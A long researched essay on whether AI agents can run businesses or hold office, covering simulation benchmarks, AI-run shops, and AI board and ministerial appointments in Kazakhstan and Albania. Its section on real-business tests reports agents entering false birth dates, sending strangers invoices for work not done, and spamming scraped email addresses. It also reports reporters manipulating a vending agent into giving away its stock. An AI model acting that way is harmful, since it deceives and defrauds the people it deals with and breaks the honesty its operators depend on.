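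The program's result shows that a simple, steady strategy could make $15.8 million in this market, and no model found one as good. The paper reports no human players, so people might have missed it too. Chen and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score is about $2.2 billion, but this rough calculation assumes that almost every customer stays, and no run has come close.

The gap between the program and the best model is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the first version of the paper, Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $47.1 million, according to the Chinese news article *AI老板500天模拟经营* (金融界, 2026). The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the program beat nearly all the models at that stage. In the July revision, Claude Fable 5's best result was almost three-quarters lower, and the program beat every model.

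No CEO-Bench results seem to be public for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, compared with $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so models are getting better at this kind of work.

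However, success in one simulation doesn't guarantee success in another. Claude Fable 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.7 on CEO-Bench, but Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about $5,700 for it with the vending machines, just over half of Opus 4.7's average of $10,937. A vending business can earn steadily once it has good suppliers and products, whereas the software company has to lose money first.

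### Games and board meetings with human players

An older experiment did include people. From February to July 2024, 344 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o each ran a car company in a game that used real data on prices and sales and included the disruption caused by Covid-19. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), the AI did better than the people on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. The game's virtual board, which could dismiss chief executives who did badly, dismissed GPT-4o sooner than the human players.

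These two results are compatible because a strategy can earn more each year but less overall if it raises the risk of dismissal. Suppose one chief executive earns 12 a year but has a 10 per cent chance of dismissal at the end of each year, while another earns 10 with a 2 per cent chance. Over 20 years, the first lasts 8.8 years on average and earns about 105, and the second lasts 16.6 years and earns about 166. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer models may handle shocks better, but a comparison of average profits would still leave out the risk of dismissal.

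Researchers at the Wharton and INSEAD business schools had groups of people and a group of AI agents, each acting as a board, discuss the same business case. Evaluators rated the discussions on eight criteria. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that the AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusivity and planning how to carry out the decision. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. Experts found the AI board weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

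The experiment covered a single case, and the evaluators judged the discussion because the decision was hypothetical and had no results. The format also suits language models, because the case papers presumably contained everything the board needed to know. A real director may know something the papers leave out, such as that the target company's best engineer is about to resign. The experiment is better evidence that AI agents can prepare a board meeting than that they could replace the board.

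### What simulations leave out

CEO-Bench represents a product by a single quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for new features. They also left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. The model has no tools for hiring or dismissing anyone, so it never has to persuade a talented engineer to stay or find out that a manager has been hiding bad news.

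The simulation includes a simple form of negotiation. A business customer's counter-offers start below the highest price it would accept and move towards that price by a formula. For example, a customer with a limit of $100 that starts at $60 and halves the gap each time will offer $60, then $80, then $90. After a set number of rounds, the customer stops replying. The formula does not account for a customer learning that a rival paid less.

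In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, and the model being tested can win better terms from them by making unrealistic promises. Chen and colleagues sensibly prevented this by using formulas, but as a result the model doesn't have to judge whether somebody is lying.

### Shops and start-ups run by agents

Running a real business exposes an AI to problems that the simulations leave out. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI ran a vending machine, made bad deals and had what Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, calls an identity crisis. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock, something a simulated customer that follows a pricing formula would never try.

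Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of the staff. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. This was a small test of choosing people, because lateness is easy to count. Deciding which of two capable managers should run a division is much harder.

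The shop was still losing money in September, and the visitor whose account Slashdot summarises found no customers there. Schäfer reports, however, that the staff were satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If Barmann is right, the shop's losses are weak evidence about AI management, because publicity may be worth more to the owner than sales.

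Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. But so few sales would not pay a human manager's wages either. The café was not compared with a similar one run by a person, so the losses could be due to the location or the idea as much as to Mona.

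In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the newest public models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and 77 hours from 30 November to make a profit (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Andon Labs said the model had calculated that doing nothing was most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was still correct for these businesses, because a business that spent nothing would have done better than all 15.

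Claude Fable 5.2 came second, with an average loss of $203, although it made 11 of the 12 sales. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711. They spent roughly $156 per sale, and the average sale brought in about $63. It turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its adverts into sales, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, which would almost have covered its costs if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days, but these losses exclude the cost of running the models.

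The models also differed in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon, which came last with an average loss of $256, twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. The behaviour was worse in September, when Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. A simulation that leaves out the law can't detect this behaviour and might reward it if a simulated customer paid.

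### Work that is hard to check

AI systems have done far better in mathematics and programming than in these businesses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They cite their own test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

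One likely cause is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This works well when a computer can check each attempt, for example by testing whether a program runs. It is harder to do when success is ill-defined or takes years to appear, as with a decision to enter a new market.

Tests by other organisations gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures how long a task takes people and whether models can complete it. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could handle doubled every four months. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong's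 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a trial of six models at Epoch AI, a research group, using the group's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Most, but not all, of a chief executive's work is open-ended. A model could set stock levels or forecast cash, where errors soon become visible, while a person decides what the company should sell. Despite the gap, AI may also contribute substantially to open-ended work. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which would be possible if people supplied the judgement and models did much of the remaining work.

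CEO-Bench is meant to test strategy, but it is itself a verifiable task because a computer can check the final cash balance. Developers could therefore train models on it or on similar simulations, and the models' scores might then rise faster than their ability to run real companies. This training might also teach general habits, such as keeping a cash reserve, so a higher score could still reflect some real improvement. Testing models on real businesses with new products and customers would be a better check.

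### A fair test against human executives

Human executives are also hard to score. Suppose that luck gives a company's yearly return a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that a good chief executive adds 3 points a year. Her company would return less than a similar one run by an average chief executive in about 47 years out of 100. Even over ten years, the average executive's company would have a 41 per cent chance of the higher return. To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference within a year, researchers would need nearly 1,600 companies run by AI and as many run by people.

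PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a plan by the start-up Skyfall AI to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue. Even if revenue doubles, one company can't settle whether an AI can do a chief executive's work, because the revenue might have grown anyway. Revenue is also a poor target, since a company can raise it by selling below cost.

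A simulation can remove some of the luck by giving every player the same markets. If events that all players share account for 90 per cent of the variation in results, comparing players market by market takes only a tenth as many trials. The reduction may be smaller in practice, since GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs with the same seed on CEO-Bench ranged from bankruptcy to $11.3 million.

The players should include experienced executives as well as students, and neither they nor the models should have seen the markets before. People and models should get the same information and number of attempts, and every run should count. The score should include the value of the remaining business, with penalties for breaking the law. Some executives should also have AI advice, because a company can choose a chief executive who uses AI.

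A retail chain with several hundred similar shops could repeat the comparison outside a simulation. It could randomly assign each shop to a manager, a manager with AI advice, or an AI agent with people to do the physical work, and compare profits, staff departures and complaints after two years. This would measure how well AI manages a shop, which is a much smaller job than running the chain. Decisions such as whether to buy a rival are too rare for such a trial. Researchers could instead ask experienced directors to rate the reasoning behind each decision before its outcome is known, without telling them whether the reasoning came from a person or an AI.

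## Whether an AI can legally be a director, minister or candidate

Directors, ministers and members of parliament must be persons in law, and usually natural persons, meaning human beings. An AI system is neither a natural person nor a corporate one, so it could not join the board of most companies even if it outperformed experienced directors in a fair test.

### Why a company is a person and an AI is not

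In law, a person is anything that can have rights and duties of its own, such as the right to own property or the duty to repay a debt. Lawyers call this legal capacity and distinguish it from the capacity to act, which is the ability to exercise those rights without somebody else's help. A baby has legal capacity and can inherit a house, but a guardian would have to handle any sale.

A company can't think or feel, but it becomes a legal person when the state registers it. So even if an AI has no mind, that alone can't explain why it isn't a legal person. Legislatures gave companies this status because it was useful, and added rules to make it work. A register identifies each company, creditors can claim against the company's own assets, and human directors sign on its behalf.

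An AI system has no such arrangements. Suppose one ordered the closure of a maternity unit and a family sued over the resulting harm. The system would have no money to pay them, so they would have to sue the ministry or the supplier. It would also be hard to say exactly what they were suing, because one model can run as thousands of copies at once and its developer may replace it the following month.

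A legislature could fill these gaps, for example with a register of AI systems and compulsory insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status. Even with it, a robot could not have been a director in many countries, because they don't let companies serve as directors even though companies are legal persons.

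### Who may sit on a board

Company laws differ in how many of the directors must be human.

| Law | Rule | Can a company serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware General Corporation Law, section 141(b) | Every director must be a natural person | No |
| UK Companies Act 2006, section 155 | At least one director must be a natural person | Yes, alongside a human |
| German Stock Corporation Act, section 76(3) | Every member of the management board must be a natural person with full legal capacity | No |

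Delaware's rule matters most in practice because most of the largest American companies are incorporated there. The state's section on officers, who include the chief executive, does not use the words "natural person". But it is worded as though a person holds each office, so an AI doesn't qualify as chief executive either.

British law requires a company to have at least one human director. An AI can't be the second director, because the Companies Act defines a director as a person who occupies the position, but another company can. Suppose a retailer appoints one human director and a firm called Decider Ltd, which does whatever a program recommends. Decider Ltd must have a human director of its own, who has to approve each decision and carries a director's legal duties. British law therefore lets people act on an AI's advice through any number of companies, but a human director could still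 refuse to follow it.

Germany's rule also excludes some humans, such as children, so being human is evidently not enough. Board members must be able to make legally binding commitments and answer for what they do.

American law offers a less direct route through the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can write most of its internal rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that a founder could write an agreement requiring the LLC to follow an algorithm and then leave. The LLC would still be a legal person, but no human would run it. State laws generally dissolve an LLC that has no members left, so the founder would need a way to avoid that, such as setting up two LLCs that own each other. No court seems to have tested the idea.

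Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. These laws change little for now, since no AI had that status. They mainly prevent a judge from granting it later, and a future legislature could repeal them. They also don't block Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company.

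Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI personhood and bar an AI from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. In most companies an AI already can't be a director, so the bill would make more difference to less regulated posts, such as manager of an LLC.

### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. The fund holds the state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies, including its railways and much of its energy industry. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs in a closed network on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so that no information leaves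 the country.

The fund calls SKAI an independent member. An independent director normally has no ties to the company that could affect their judgement. The fund chose SKAI's documents and partly owns the company that runs its hardware, and the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, appointed it. The people whose proposals SKAI assesses could change how it works, although this doesn't prove that it is biased.

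Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the first meeting with SKAI present. The official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), gives the agenda as the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that full-year purchases would far exceed the plan, partly because of a locomotive deal.

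The same figures show that the average producer received about 82 per cent more money, while the number of domestic producers with contracts fell from 516 to 497. A sceptical director might have asked about this, but the account does not mention anyone raising it. The account describes SKAI giving information, which is the lowest of the six levels at which an AI could enter a decision.

The account does not describe a vote on any particular item either. According to Birchall, the fund's chief executive says that SKAI "voted on all the items". That leaves open whether it ever voted against a proposal, which would be the most useful thing to know about a director meant to improve decisions.

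Birchall also reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the country's law on joint-stock companies, under which "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." A separate law governs the fund, but the joint-stock law applies wherever the separate law has no different rule.

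The fund answered, in a letter to an association of minority shareholders, that the special law does have a rule, which provides that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov replies that this settles who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. If it replaced the ordinary eligibility conditions, the government could also put a company on the board, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not allow. Ospanov's reading seems better.

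By 2026 official descriptions of SKAI had become more cautious. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft share-listing document for the national railway company, lists the board as the prime minister, the head of the fund's management, four independent directors and, separately, SKAI, which it describes as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The fund had originally told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director.

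### Whether SKAI's vote is more than advice

If the rule that directors must be natural persons applies, SKAI is not a director and its vote has no legal force. The vote could still affect a decision if the board counts it.

The board has six human members and SKAI, so a proposal needs four of seven votes to pass. SKAI can change the result only when the humans split three to three. If each human independently supports a proposal 95 per cent of the time, such a split happens about once in 470 votes. At 80 per cent, it happens about once in 12. Real directors influence one another and often settle their disagreements before the meeting, so the rate for most boards is probably closer to one in 470.

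A decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote would also be the easiest to challenge in court. Under Kazakh law, a director who voted against a decision can challenge it if the board did not follow the required procedure. A shareholder can also do so if the decision harms its interests or the company's. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge would most likely have to come from a director who voted against the decision. A director would have a strong reason to sue if SKAI had broken a tie, but little reason to sue over a six-to-nothing vote.

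Outsiders could still lose money if a court annuls a board decision because SKAI took part. The board decides on large acquisitions, bond issues and other borrowing, so Ospanov advises investors to obtain written promises of compensation in case this happens. He also sees a problem with postal votes, because somebody would have to sign SKAI's ballot and directors may not delegate their work. If an employee signs it, a court might treat the employee as the voter, or the ballot as a forbidden delegation.

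Advice can have more effect than a vote like this. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. In such a case the AI has no seat, so nobody can object to its eligibility, but a director changes a vote because of its recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI has real authority without formal authority. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment company, openly gave an AI called Aiden Insight a similar role as a board observer, which follows the discussion and offers analysis but does not vote.

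Calling an AI's output a vote might change how people behave even if the vote has no legal force. Directors may find it harder to ignore an entry in the minutes than a paragraph in a briefing, and if SKAI votes first, they may follow it. Or they may take it less seriously because they know it doesn't count. The fund could measure how often SKAI's vote changes decisions by having its human directors record their positions before and after they see it.

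### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama promised that public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". Albanian prosecutors have charged 30 former senior officials with corruption.

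DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella, though announced as a minister, was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. Instead, Rama received responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister". According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

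Rama let Diella address parliament during his own speech on 18 September. The avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the spectacle had drawn the opposition into debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

Before Diella, Romania gave a government title to another AI, an adviser called Ion introduced in March 2023. Ion's live conversation with the prime minister later turned out to be staged, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Ion's website stopped working in early 2025.

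Diella still had its ministerial title in November 2026, but nobody has shown that it has decided a tender. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (May 2026), Brojka concluded from her enquiries that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's computer systems, would buy a different AI system for procurement. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in several tasks, such as drafting requests for bids, monitoring contracts, and helping to freeze a tender automatically after a complaint and unfreeze it later. Brojka found nothing in the amendments about who would be liable for errors, and she considers the claim that AI will reduce corruption unsupported.

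In November 2026, fourteen months after the announcement, AI in procurement was still mostly a plan. On 11 November, 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama continued to speak of a procurement process run entirely by AI. Six days later he presented a more centralised system in which AI would analyse risks, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Analysing risks is decision support, and a person can still award the contract. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a virtual assistant named Gjoni is also due to join Diella.

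The government has also promised AI assistants to members of parliament. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes 83 of them, due by the end of 2026, which would brief members on sessions they missed and suggest replies in debates. Parliament is supposed to hold the government to account, so members would have reason to ask who controls the assistants.

Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use her face and voice for one year for the e-Albania chatbot. Bisha says that nobody told her the chatbot would become a minister and that she found out while watching the cabinet presentation at home. She sued the government and Rama, among others, for €1 million and asked the court to suspend the use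 of her image. The government says her claim has no basis.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, under restrictions that included house arrest. Prosecutors were investigating suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. The case is separate from Bisha's, and an investigation does not prove guilt. But it is relevant to Rama's promise, because software can't be more resistant to corruption than the people who can alter it.

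Kayser-Bril argues that an AI could make corruption easier. Officials who want to favour a company usually need the cooperation of others, any of whom might talk. If a program chose the winning bidder and nobody could inspect it, someone could change its code or training data to favour one company and leave little trace. He describes this as a possible abuse and does not accuse anyone of it. The danger would be smaller if auditors could rerun each decision on a stored copy of the program and compare the results.

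### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant passages of two presidential decrees. One appointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September 2025 and the other appointed his cabinet three days later. The members argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law.

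The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The judges noted that they had never before dealt with such a question about AI. They held that using AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who is accountable for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

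The opposition members still lost, because the court found that none of the three grounds it considered allowed it to review the decrees.

| What the court can review | Why this case did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Whether a general rule is constitutional | The passages affected only the prime minister and set no general rule |
| A dispute between branches of the state over their powers | The 39 members were not a party to such a dispute or directly harmed by one |
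| Whether the holder of a constitutional office is eligible | Diella does not hold a constitutional office |

The full decision, published on 9 November, explains the last point. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity or the ability to act independently. The constitutional rules on who may become a minister and what other jobs a minister may hold therefore do not apply to it. There is also no ministry of AI in the legal sense, because no such body has its own organisation, property or legal responsibility. The judges regarded Diella as an instrument for processing data in public tenders. This may overstate its role, since Brojka expected a different system to do this work.

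The members had argued, in effect, that Diella could not be a minister. The court agreed that Diella was not one, but concluded that this left no minister whose eligibility it could check, so the appointment stood. If Rama had named a child, the court could presumably have examined whether a child may hold the office.

The reasoning is consistent, but it lets a government use the title of minister for something that isn't one. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional. An argument for their side is that a title can mislead people even if it confers no powers. A business that receives a message from "the minister" may not know that a court considers the sender a tool. Eight days after the full decision appeared, 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reported that "Minister Diella" had presented the new procurement system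 in a video.

Still, the ruling may restrict Rama's use of Diella more than a simple annulment would have. If the court had only removed the words "virtual minister", he could have given the program the same work under another name. But the principle that a tool cannot take over public powers applies whatever the tool is called. So it seems a losing bidder could contest the result of a tender if Diella alone had chosen the winner, because no official with the power to award the contract would have done so. However, the court found that it could not review the decrees, so lawyers may argue over how far its general remarks are binding.

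The same reasoning would be more awkward for Samruk-Kazyna than for Rama, who never needed Diella to have a vote. Samruk-Kazyna could argue that the natural-person rule does not apply because SKAI is an instrument and not a director. That would protect the appointment from the regulator, but Samruk-Kazyna would also have to admit that SKAI has no vote.

### AI candidates and the people who would take their seats

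Election laws rarely need to mention AI, because their age and citizenship requirements already exclude it. A candidate for the British Parliament must be at least 18 and a citizen of Britain, Ireland or a qualifying Commonwealth country. A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years. So every AI that has appeared on a ballot has done so through a human candidate.

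Some AI candidacies never reached the ballot. In 2017 a Russian YouTuber started a petition to run Alisa, the virtual assistant made by the technology company Yandex, for president. Kayser-Bril found no sign that he tried to register it. In New Zealand, a chatbot called SAM was promoted to voters as offering "true representation", but its social media posts stopped in March 2018, two years before the next general election.

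Andrew Gray, a lawyer, stood as an "AI-powered" candidate in a 2023 parliamentary by-election in northern England and received 99 of about 36,000 votes. He planned to understand his constituents' views by using Polis, software that collects people's opinions on many statements and finds where they agree. Gray himself would have held the seat, so the AI's role was closer to that of a polling service than that of an officeholder.

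Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024 under the name AI Steve, an avatar that talked with residents at any hour and gathered their policy ideas. Volunteers were to score the proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as they decided. He received 179 votes, or about 0.3 per cent.

If Endacott had won, he would have been the member of Parliament, and his vote would have counted even if he had ignored the avatar. Nobody could have enforced his promise to follow it. A contract would not have helped, because the House of Commons resolved in 1947 that members may not make agreements with outside bodies that limit their independence in Parliament. Germany's constitution also frees members of its parliament from all orders and instructions. These rules, which protect voters from members who have sold their votes, also prevent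 a member from legally committing to follow an AI system.

In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could run for office. Miller was one, so he stayed on the ballot, and he received 327 of about 11,500 votes. If he had won and done everything VIC recommended, he would have had the same legal position as Australia's immigration minister signing the department's drafts. The city would have had a human mayor, and anyone challenging a decision would have had to prove that he had not really made it.

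An AI can lead a party more easily than it can hold a seat, because parties largely write their own rules. In September 2025 the Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party with no seats in the national parliament, announced that an AI would replace its founder, who had stepped down as leader after poor election results. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, took the formal post and said the AI would deal with matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, without dictating members' political activities.

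The low vote counts for these candidates are weak evidence of what people think of AI in office. Gray, Endacott and Miller were outsiders, who usually do badly, and a voter could like the idea of an AI representative but distrust the person offering it. Such distrust would have been reasonable in Brighton, because Endacott was chairman of Neural Voice, the company that made AI Steve. He would have controlled both the vote in Parliament and the software meant to guide it.

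## The case for giving AI systems executive authority

A parliament could change the laws that keep AI systems out of office, and some people think AI systems will eventually deserve to hold office. They usually make their case piecemeal, in interviews and articles, but their points combine into one argument with four premises.

1. An AI system will make better decisions than the people who now hold the post.
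2. It is possible to specify what "better" means.
3. The AI will pursue the goals of the institution it runs.
4. People can correct or remove it if it goes wrong.

On this argument, if all four are true, the institution should give the AI the authority to decide. This also assumes that whoever decides best should have the power to decide, and some objections to that assumption would apply even if the AI made perfect decisions.

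### Who makes the case, and why

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview for Conversations with Tyler, he said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would certainly do the job better than he would, as Angelo reports in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (2026). Among the heads of other companies that sell AI, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company thinks a chief executive's work may be some of the easiest for an AI to do, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella considers an AI running a whole company far-fetched, according to Huxiu's *21世纪CEO会否被AI取代？* (2026).

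Albania's Edi Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders incorruptible. The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) "could be a grave mistake". It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

Advocates can point out that an AI has no relatives to enrich and doesn't get tired. The Australian minister who had at most 43 minutes for two files would have had to read about 16 pages a minute, which is easy for a language model. An AI can also apply one standard to every case, whereas New York judges who saw similar defendants differed in how many they released. Robodebt used software, but people kept the scheme going for four years after government lawyers warned that it was unlawful. Huxiu's article argues that humans have been far more foolish and wicked than an AI is likely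 to be.

Some advocates add that an AI would be cheaper. TechRadar's *'It allows workers to experiment with the same logic'* describes developers who reportedly lost their jobs in an "AI transformation" and built an AI to replace the chief executive. Huxiu puts the pay of American chief executives at about 300 times that of an ordinary worker. If the worker earns $60,000, the chief executive earns $18 million. That is 0.09 per cent of sales at a company with sales of $20 billion, so an AI that made slightly worse decisions could easily cost the company more than it saved in pay.

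The arguments so far don't explain why an AI should have authority instead of giving advice. The best reason is that, in the experiments Vaccaro and her co-authors analysed, when the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it did worse on average than the AI alone. If an AI were better at the whole job, letting a human overrule it might make the results worse.

### Whether an AI would decide better

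The evidence that AI can outperform professionals is strongest for expert judgements with a known answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

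The Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that the test used 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got only 22 per cent right. But the physicians were generalists, so the test did not compare the AI with the specialists or teams who normally handle such cases in hospitals. It also did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, though Microsoft plans to study the system in a Boston hospital.

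Even perfect diagnosis would not show that an AI could run the health ministry. Each medical case had a confirmed diagnosis, and the AI could order the tests it needed. A minister deciding whether to close a maternity unit has no confirmed answer to find, and some relevant facts, such as whether the night doctors are about to resign, aren't in any file. Some of the minister's work does resemble diagnosis, such as identifying hospitals with unusually high injury rates, and an AI may well do that work better.

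Success at diagnosis is also weak evidence that an AI system can manage a company. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that MAI-DxO got its best results with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 ran the simulated software company in CEO-Bench, it went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Much of the gain in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, so AI may improve at management too, though this is a forecast.

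Companies that already claim to have an AI chief executive provide little evidence for giving AI systems executive authority. Stuff's *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO* (2026) names the Chinese video game company NetDragon Websoft and the Polish drinks company Dictador, and calls such appointments probable publicity stunts. Altman has changed his position. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports that he said in July 2026 that people want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions, and that AIs "really deeply struggle with" a kind of judgement that people are good at.

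An AI should be compared with the best person available for a post, because an institution that can replace a poor leader with an AI can usually replace her with a better person. Advocates can reply that the AI only has to be better than the current leader, but that standard is too low. Suppose a chief executive makes sound decisions 55 per cent of the time, an AI would manage 65 per cent, and the best available human candidate would manage 70. The AI beats the chief executive, but the board should hire the candidate, perhaps with an AI adviser.

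### Whether anyone can specify "better"

People who agree on every fact about the maternity unit can still disagree about closing it, because they weigh safety, access and cost differently. A more capable AI could estimate the facts more accurately, but that would not settle how much each consideration should count.

The AI could ask the residents what they want. Surveys would help, but might not produce a single answer. Suppose the town divides into three equal-sized groups.

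| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most worried about emergencies | Close | Midwife-run | Keep as it is |
| Expecting low-risk births | Midwife-run | Keep as it is | Close |
| Opposed to births without a doctor nearby | Keep as it is | Close | Midwife-run |

Two-thirds of residents prefer closing the unit to making it midwife-run, two-thirds prefer making it midwife-run to keeping it as it is, and two-thirds prefer keeping it as it is to closing it. Whichever option the AI chose, two-thirds of residents would prefer a particular alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Even with exact information about every resident's preferences, an AI would still need a rule for combining them, and different rules can produce different winners.

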